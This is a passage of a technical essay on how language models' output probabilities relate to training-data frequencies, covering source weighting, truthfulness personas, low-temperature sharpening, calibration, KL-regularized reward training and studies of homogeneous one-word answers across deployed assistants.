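Krasheninnikov and colleagues haven't settled why it happens. One hypothesis is that training on a definition with the reliable tag changes the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the matching answers would. They found some evidence of this alignment but did not find its cause. When they asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never encountered than on those with the reliable tag, which fits badly with any simple explanation based on trust. All the data was artificial, and they list a test on real training data as future work.

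Neither experiment shows that a finished model will weigh sources well when they appear in its prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting texts. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently put reliable sources ahead of unreliable ones, even when explicitly told to ignore the unreliable source. Reasoning models did better than others.

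### Writers who are right about many things

Truthful writers may also resemble one another in ways that a network can detect. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network groups writers who share beliefs and style, infers from a prompt which group its writer belongs to, and continues the text as that group would.

One experiment used made-up arithmetic to test whether a network would extend an author's truthfulness to an operator it had not seen that author use. Each equation named its author and used an operator with a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, two authors nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, and a third nearly always used the false ones. Four other authors appeared with only three of the operators, and the network had to predict how they would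 use the fourth. It gave the true answer for the one of these four who had been truthful so far and the false answer for the one who had not.

In a second corpus, the first three authors were each right about different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful authors. The network showed no clear pattern and gave false answers even for the most truthful of the four authors. Both corpora contained the true meaning of every operator, but the second lacked a link between being right about one operator and being right about another.

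So the network gave the answer that fit the author it had inferred, whether or not that author was truthful. This is the same weighting of sources by how well they fit the prompt described earlier, applied to a question the author had never answered. It neither departs from the frequencies nor sharpens them. Measurements of the network's internal state are consistent with this, since they could recover both the true and the false answer whichever kind of author was named in the equation.

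This would explain why a little training can make a model more truthful on subjects the training didn't cover. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an assistant based on a Llama model, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. On other TruthfulQA questions, about unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions left it no higher than 39%. The model could probably produce many of the right answers already, and the training changed which writers it imitated. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many of the questions have a false premise.

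### A model that plays better than its teachers

If a model only reproduces what people wrote, it seems that it could never do better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this for sampling at temperature 1. Suppose k experts with answer distributions f₁ to f_k each supply an equal share of the training data for every question. A model at the minimum of the loss learns their average, f̄. If R is the expected score of a distribution, then

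R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

because the expected score of a mixture is the average of the individual scores, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

Lowering the temperature breaks this limit. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the toy corpus, Canberra's probability rises from 70% to 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.98% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the most frequent answer, which amounts to a majority vote.

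Suppose each of many chess players finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that matches their frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, the model plays that move nearly every time, which is more often than any of the players.

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from Lichess, leaving out all players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. At temperature 1, they didn't surpass the strongest players in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 chose the best move, as judged by a chess engine, 30% of the time at the low temperature, up from 23%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions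 where the choice of move mattered a lot.

A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them at any temperature. In common positions, the moves in its training data varied less than in the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why averaging across players helped less, since it removes mistakes only when different players make different ones.

This is pure sharpening. The model's probabilities can match the corpus exactly, and the improvement comes from how someone draws an answer from them. That doesn't require a preference for good moves, and the paper says it offers no evidence that a model could find solutions human experts couldn't.

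Vote splitting works in the same way. When Krestnikov's models always chose the most probable next token, the one with 12 million parameters solved 47% of new problems after training with random errors and 32% after training with a consistent false rule. Measured by shares of probability, a model of that size had shown no preference for the truth. Random errors did less harm when the model chose the most probable token because they divided the probability among many wrong answers, leaving too little for any one of them.

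Sharpening makes a model less accurate when the most common answer is wrong. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a model that matches their frequencies falls into it 60% of the time, and at a low temperature it almost always does. If seven of the ten documents about Australia's capital had said "Sydney", low-temperature sampling would have raised the probability of that wrong answer to 99.98%.

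The proof also assumes that every expert contributes equally to every question, which people who write for the web don't do. Suppose a doctor is right about medicine 90% of the time and about law 50% of the time, and a lawyer the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time across both subjects. If both write equally about both, a model that matches the corpus frequencies, sampled at temperature 1, is also right 70% of the time. But if each writes only about their own subject, the same model is right 90% of the time on both. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility and leave its analysis to later work. A follow-up with simulated experts, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds "skill selection" and "skill generalization" to the removal of errors as ways for a model to outdo its sources. All three depend on properties of the training data, such as its diversity.

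## How closely trained models match known frequencies

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers can't check a model of English against it. Instead, they invent languages whose probabilities they set themselves, train models on samples, and compare the models' probabilities with the true ones. This tests pretraining against its own objective, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes as density estimation, or approximating the distribution that the training text came from. For real questions, researchers usually measure calibration instead, but a model can be calibrated without matching any particular frequency. Assistants need to be considered separately because post-training changes the target.

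### Two million number names

Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, used the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words, as a language. They chose a probability for every number, drew a sample a tenth the size of the language, and used it to train a transformer with 6.3 million parameters. When all numbers were equally likely, the sample would have missed about 90% of them. A model that matched its corpus exactly would give those numbers a probability of zero. The trained model gave nearly all numbers about the same probability, so it had estimated the probabilities the researchers chose instead of copying the frequencies in its corpus.

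The researchers tried five distributions and estimated the KL divergence from each at the start and end of training:

| Distribution over the numbers | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Linear (larger numbers are likelier) | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial (a narrow peak at one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |

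The network learned the wave that repeats every ten numbers but not the one that repeats every three. You can tell where a number falls in the ten-number pattern from the end of its name. In the three-number pattern, the probability depends on the remainder after division by 3, which can't be read from any single word in the name. Numbers with a remainder of 1 were about 14 times as common in this language as numbers with a remainder of 2, but the model gave both kinds roughly the same probability. It averaged over the two kinds, like the model that had to share one prediction between two contexts. A larger network might learn to divide by 3, so this is a limit of one small model and not of the training method.

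Ranga and colleagues count the binomial distribution as learned because the model's curve looks almost identical to the true one. They attribute the high divergence, 24.9, to the measure's sensitivity to probabilities near zero. But their estimate is half the average squared difference between the model's log-probabilities and the true ones, so the model was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on at least some numbers, even though it had learned the distribution's overall shape.

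The model also gave too much probability to short numbers that occur inside longer ones, including the numbers up to ten, the multiples of ten and "one hundred". For example, it gave far too much to "one", which is as rare as any other complete text in the uniform language but appears in many longer names, such as "one hundred and nine". We would expect this from a network that shares counts between contexts, since it only partly distinguishes "one" as a whole text from "one" as the start of a longer text. The researchers suggest that a model trained on more "yes" answers than "no" answers would similarly be biased towards "yes" on every question, although they didn't test that.

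### Sentences with known probabilities

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell used a language closer to English than number names are. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated that model as the true language. They could then calculate the exact probability of any text it generated and train new models on its output.

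Whole sentences have tiny probabilities. In this language, "so what's going to happen?" occurs about once in 36 million sentences, and a longer sentence about fisheries and the financial crisis occurs about once in 10¹⁸. A model therefore has to estimate the probabilities of nearly all sentences without having them in its training data.

After training on a million sentences, the new models gave sentences from the language too little probability on average, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Any imperfect model would show an average shortfall, because for sentences drawn from the true distribution, the average of ln p(true) − ln p(model) is the KL divergence, which is positive unless the two distributions are identical. Small errors at each token also compound over a sentence, as they do over copied passages.

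The model's error depended on how rare a sentence was, and the missing probability didn't go to the most common sentences. To find where it went, LeBrun and colleagues damaged half a million test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, up to 30 times each. The model underestimated the probability of the intact sentences and overestimated that of the badly damaged ones. When the researchers supplied fresh sentences until the model had trained on 30 million, the error fell at first and then levelled off.

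This fits the asymmetry of the KL divergence, which penalizes a model much more for leaving out real text than for adding text that doesn't occur. The probability that rare sentences lost went to gibberish rather than to popular sentences, so the study is not evidence that a base model shifts probability from minority views to majority ones. The models were small by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that text from a GPT-2 model is probably less structured than real English.

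### Too narrow or too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) later tested whether training makes a model's answers too similar. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they measured the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. For the toy corpus, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model is too narrow if its answers match more often than answers drawn from the true distribution, and too varied if they match less often.

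In one experiment, researchers trained 10,000 small transformers on samples of different sizes from an artificial language with 1,024 tokens, in which each token depends on the previous 16. These transformers can represent the language exactly, so any mismatch had to come from limited data or imperfect training. With the smallest samples, the models' predictions were too spread out, because they started nearly uniform and training hadn't moved them far enough. With most of the larger samples, the predictions were too narrow.

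Random error alone can make models too narrow. Suppose the true split is 50/50, half of all training runs end at 70/30, and the other half end at 30/70. The average over runs is exactly right, but two answers from any one model coincide 58% of the time instead of 50%. In general, if q varies between runs,

E[Σ q²] = Σ (E[q])² + Σ Var(q),

and the variance can only add to the total. Something similar happened with the contradictory biographies in the previous section, where GPT-2 XL was even-handed across people but favoured one answer for any given person.

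Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in this measure is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. For the toy corpus and a model that gives Canberra 90%, the gap is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24 and the limit is √0.154, or 0.39. As a model's loss approaches the minimum, the diversity of its answers must therefore approach the true diversity. But a model that gives Canberra 30% and Sydney 70% also has exactly the true diversity, even though its most likely answer is wrong. A diversity test can therefore show that a model doesn't match the corpus frequencies, but not that it does.

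### What calibration leaves open

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration is measured over groups of cases, so it does not show whether any individual probability is right.

Suppose a model gives the leading answer a probability of 70% on every question, but that answer's true frequency is 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half. The model is perfectly calibrated because the average frequency is 70%, yet its probability is off by 20 percentage points on every question. Its loss is about 0.10 nats per question higher than that of a model that matches the frequencies.

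No adjustment based only on the model's confidence can reduce this loss. The model gives 70% for every question, which is the best single number for all of them, so it could do better only by distinguishing the two kinds of question. A calibrated model therefore makes the best use of the distinctions already in its confidence, but to match frequencies it must also make every other distinction that affects the answer.

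### Grouping answers by meaning

Measuring calibration is simple for multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. Open questions are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple use a function B to sort responses into groups. A group's probability is the total probability of its responses. The model's confidence on a question is the probability of the most probable group, and the model is B-calibrated if, among questions with the same confidence, that group is correct at a rate equal to the confidence.

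They connect this with the training loss. Let c be the model's confidence on some set of questions, and a the share of those questions on which the largest group is right. Now multiply the probability of every response in that group by eᵗ, and rescale so that the probabilities still sum to one. The average loss changes by

ln(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t.

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, the same difference between model probability and observed frequency that gives the gradient for each logit in ordinary training. The expression is convex, so t = 0 is the best choice exactly when c = a. If the model is 70% confident but right 60% of the time, the best correction reduces its confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Any such correction would raise the loss if the model were right 70% of the time.

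Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any grouping B, a model is B-calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind, with t depending only on the model's confidence, lowers its expected loss. Showing that a trained model is calibrated requires two further claims, each of which they have only partly proved.

One assumption is that pretraining makes every correction that is easy to learn. An earlier theorem supports this for networks somewhat larger than the correction requires, trained to the minimum of their loss. The other assumption is that these corrections are easy to learn. This isn't obvious, because a model writes one token at a time. To make every Paris-type response less likely, it has to adjust its first token before the wording is determined. The researchers prove that a small circuit added to the model could do this if the model already represented, at each point in a response,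 the probability that the response would end up in the largest group. They don't prove that gradient descent would find that circuit.

Together these claims imply that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

### Results on four sets of questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in over 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of math questions, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They put five worked examples in each prompt and sampled 50 responses to it at temperature 1.

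| Model and style of response | Calibration |
|---|---|
| Base model, answering in a phrase or a sentence | Good in nearly every experiment |
| Base model, reasoning step by step first | Underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems |
| Post-trained model, any style | Often poor, usually overconfident |

Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones. A small model knows fewer answers, but its confidence is correspondingly lower.

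Step-by-step reasoning breaks the mechanism because the model can't predict its answer before it has reasoned. On GSM8K, the base models' most common answer after reasoning was nearly always right, but it was only a weak plurality of the 50 responses, so their confidence was far too low. The same models were calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question. The more accurately an add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was.

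The post-training comparison used three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and an instruction-tuned version, also trained with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained on preferred and rejected responses was much worse. So the effect of further training on calibration depends here on the loss.

These experiments compare a model's confidence with an answer key, not with frequencies counted in a corpus. A base model's low confidence about an obscure chess player's birthplace may reflect imperfect memorization rather than disagreement among writers. If most writers share a misconception, a model that matches the corpus will assign high probability to the wrong answer. The theory allows for this because it assumes that the test questions and their answers resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say they wouldn't expect calibration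 on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions.

Good calibration on trivia is evidence that base models get close to the lowest loss they can reach, but it is weak evidence about how they divide probability among the answers to a disputed question.

### How rewards change the target

Post-training often replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward. The model writes a response y, and a program or a second model trained on human preferences gives it a score r(y). If training only maximized the average score, the best model would always give the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even if the score measured human preferences perfectly, because giving any probability to the second-best response lowers the average.

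Developers commonly counteract this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If p₀ is the starting distribution and p the new one, training maximizes

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / p₀(y) ].

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

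where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β [ln p*(y) − ln p₀(y) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in p₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / p*(y) ].

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second is a KL divergence, which is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as tilting the base policy exponentially by the reward.

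Suppose an answer has a probability of 40% before this training and scores 1 point more than every alternative. With β = 0.5, the training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.67 to 4.9, which raises the probability to 83%.

| β | Probability of the answer after training |
|---|---|
| No training on rewards | 40% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

A minority answer has become the dominant one because a rater or a checking program scored it higher, although the corpus hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new about the question.

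Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = [p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)] × exp( [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β ).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe two consequences of this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Differences in reward have an exponential effect, so when the penalty is weak, even a trivial difference is decisive. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two answers have the same reward, their ratio stays where pretraining left it, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues note that equal rewards are common when a program checks answers and gives every correct one the same score. If a base model is 50 times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the optimum preserves that imbalance, and most of the output is still one solution.

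They conclude that the loss of variety results from the objective itself, not from a failure to optimize it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure toward less variety to the average reward itself, and finds that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

A particular kind of reward has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Skobelev and colleagues cite a finding that human raters tend to prefer responses that a base model considers likely, even among equally correct ones. If part of the reward is a × ln p₀(y), and the rest is the same for every answer, then

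p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + a/β),

which is sampling from p₀ at a temperature of 1/(1 + a/β), or 0.5 if a = β. Raters who simply like familiar phrasing would thus sharpen the model's probabilities.

All this describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Some developers also omit the KL penalty, and then only the limited length of training keeps the model near its starting point.

### Oak, hammer, serendipity

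Deployed assistants give a narrow range of answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name one member of a category, such as a tree or a tool, in a single word. The first two versions covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The October 2026 version covers 96 prompts and 105 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nearly every model answered each prompt eight times.

"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Without the one-word instruction, "oak" still came first in 95% of replies, so the instruction isn't responsible for the pattern, at least for trees.

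Parikh compared these results with general word frequencies. If models gave each answer in proportion to how common the word is, the leading answer would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. The leading answer was the most common word among the answers in only 14 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 words that models gave.

This rules out a version of the poll claim that ignores context, but not the claim itself, because the overall frequency of "potato" is weak evidence of how often people write it when asked to name a vegetable. Testing the claim would require counting the answers to such questions in the training data, which nobody has done for these models.

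A closer comparison uses psychologists' published data on the first answers that American undergraduates gave, around 2004, for 20 of the same categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. Among the students, 31% named "oak" as their first tree. The models also rarely gave the students' second most common answers. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

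When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. The models' answers were more varied here, spread over Japan, France, Canada and other countries. Students name the country they live in, which a model cannot do. Parikh acknowledges that the comparison has other weaknesses, since the students were listing as many examples as they could and are a narrow group. Still, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories, usually by a wide margin.

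Serving conditions also have some effect on the answers. Providers ignored the temperature setting for at least some models, so not all the answers are plain samples at temperature 1. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Which stage narrows the answers

The formula for rewards suggests that reinforcement learning is to blame. The evidence from open models points to an earlier stage. Parikh tested published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and these are the results for OLMo 3.1 32B:

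| Stage | Answers that match the 105 models' favourite | Entropy of the answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 3.19 |
| After instruction tuning | 54% | 1.35 |
| After training on preferences | 58% | 1.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 1.09 |

Most of the change came with instruction tuning. Two smaller series of models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, showed the same pattern.

The size of that first step is misleading, though, because a base model often continues the prompt with something that isn't an answer. Parikh therefore also measured the probabilities of about six leading answers in each category. The 32-billion-parameter base model already ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories. Instruction tuning left this figure unchanged but raised the favourite's share of the probability among those answers from 44% to 58%. By this measure, instruction tuning moderately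 sharpened an existing preference.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, go further and argue that models probably learn this homogeneity in pretraining. In their experiments, instruction tuning could reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it, and a suitable prompt alone could make base models converge in much the same way. If they are right, part of the narrowness comes from how the models are polled, because a prompt that looks like a request to an assistant selects a kind of text in which the answers vary little.

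"Serendipity" is a harder case for that view. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never picked it in 199 attempts, though that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%, so the model may have had a slight tendency to say it. After instruction tuning it was the top choice, with 14% of the answers, and later stages cut it to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples, but some of those examples show a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. Parikh presents this as a correlation and proposes retraining without those examples as a test. If the link is real, the model's answers reflected word frequencies in a few examples that resemble the prompt more than those in the trillions of other tokens it was trained on.

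Because instruction tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, it should also be able to widen a model's range of answers when its data is varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small assistants, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and found that it does. They first asked the assistants to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the assistants, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the answers of two real people from the group. After training on about 3,000 examples of individual people's responses, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1, the human level, for every assistant and survey. Training on very little data could make answers less varied. The fourth assistant started near the human level, but its ratio rose as high as 2.2 before it recovered.

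A language model moves towards the frequencies in whatever it trains on last, so neither instruction tuning nor cross-entropy inherently narrows its range of answers. The narrowing comes from the data, because developers mostly train assistants on one good response per request.

### Reading an assistant's answer as a poll

An assistant's answers may reveal little about its pretraining corpus. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, with no separate pretraining run between them. Parikh found that V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. If both models' answers reflected frequencies in the corpus they share, the two should have agreed.

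With enough samples, anyone can measure how often an assistant gives an answer. Working back to the base model's probability requires dividing by exp(r(y)/β), and outsiders know neither the rewards nor β. Suppose that an assistant gives some answer 83% of the time, and that β was 0.5. The base model's probability then depends entirely on how the reward for this answer compared with the reward for the others:

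| Reward advantage of the answer | Probability in the base model |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% |
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 8% |

The same 83% could appear whether nearly everyone expressed the view or hardly anyone did. Even the correct row of the table would give only the base model's probability, which itself differs from the frequency in the corpus.

The formula implies that when raters and checking programs score two answers equally, training on rewards preserves the ratio of their probabilities, although instruction tuning may already have changed it. The relative probabilities an assistant gives two harmless examples could therefore carry some information about the corpus. Those it gives to answers on a political or medical question carry much less, because developers give raters the most detailed instructions on such questions.

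Asking several assistants doesn't solve the problem. On Parikh's evidence, someone who asks three of them draws three samples from nearly the same distribution. When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly agree on the second most common. For example, when they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard. An answer missing from the assistants' replies may also still be one that people give. "Tomato" was the first vegetable that came to mind for 11% of the students, but it made up only 0.2% of the models' answers.
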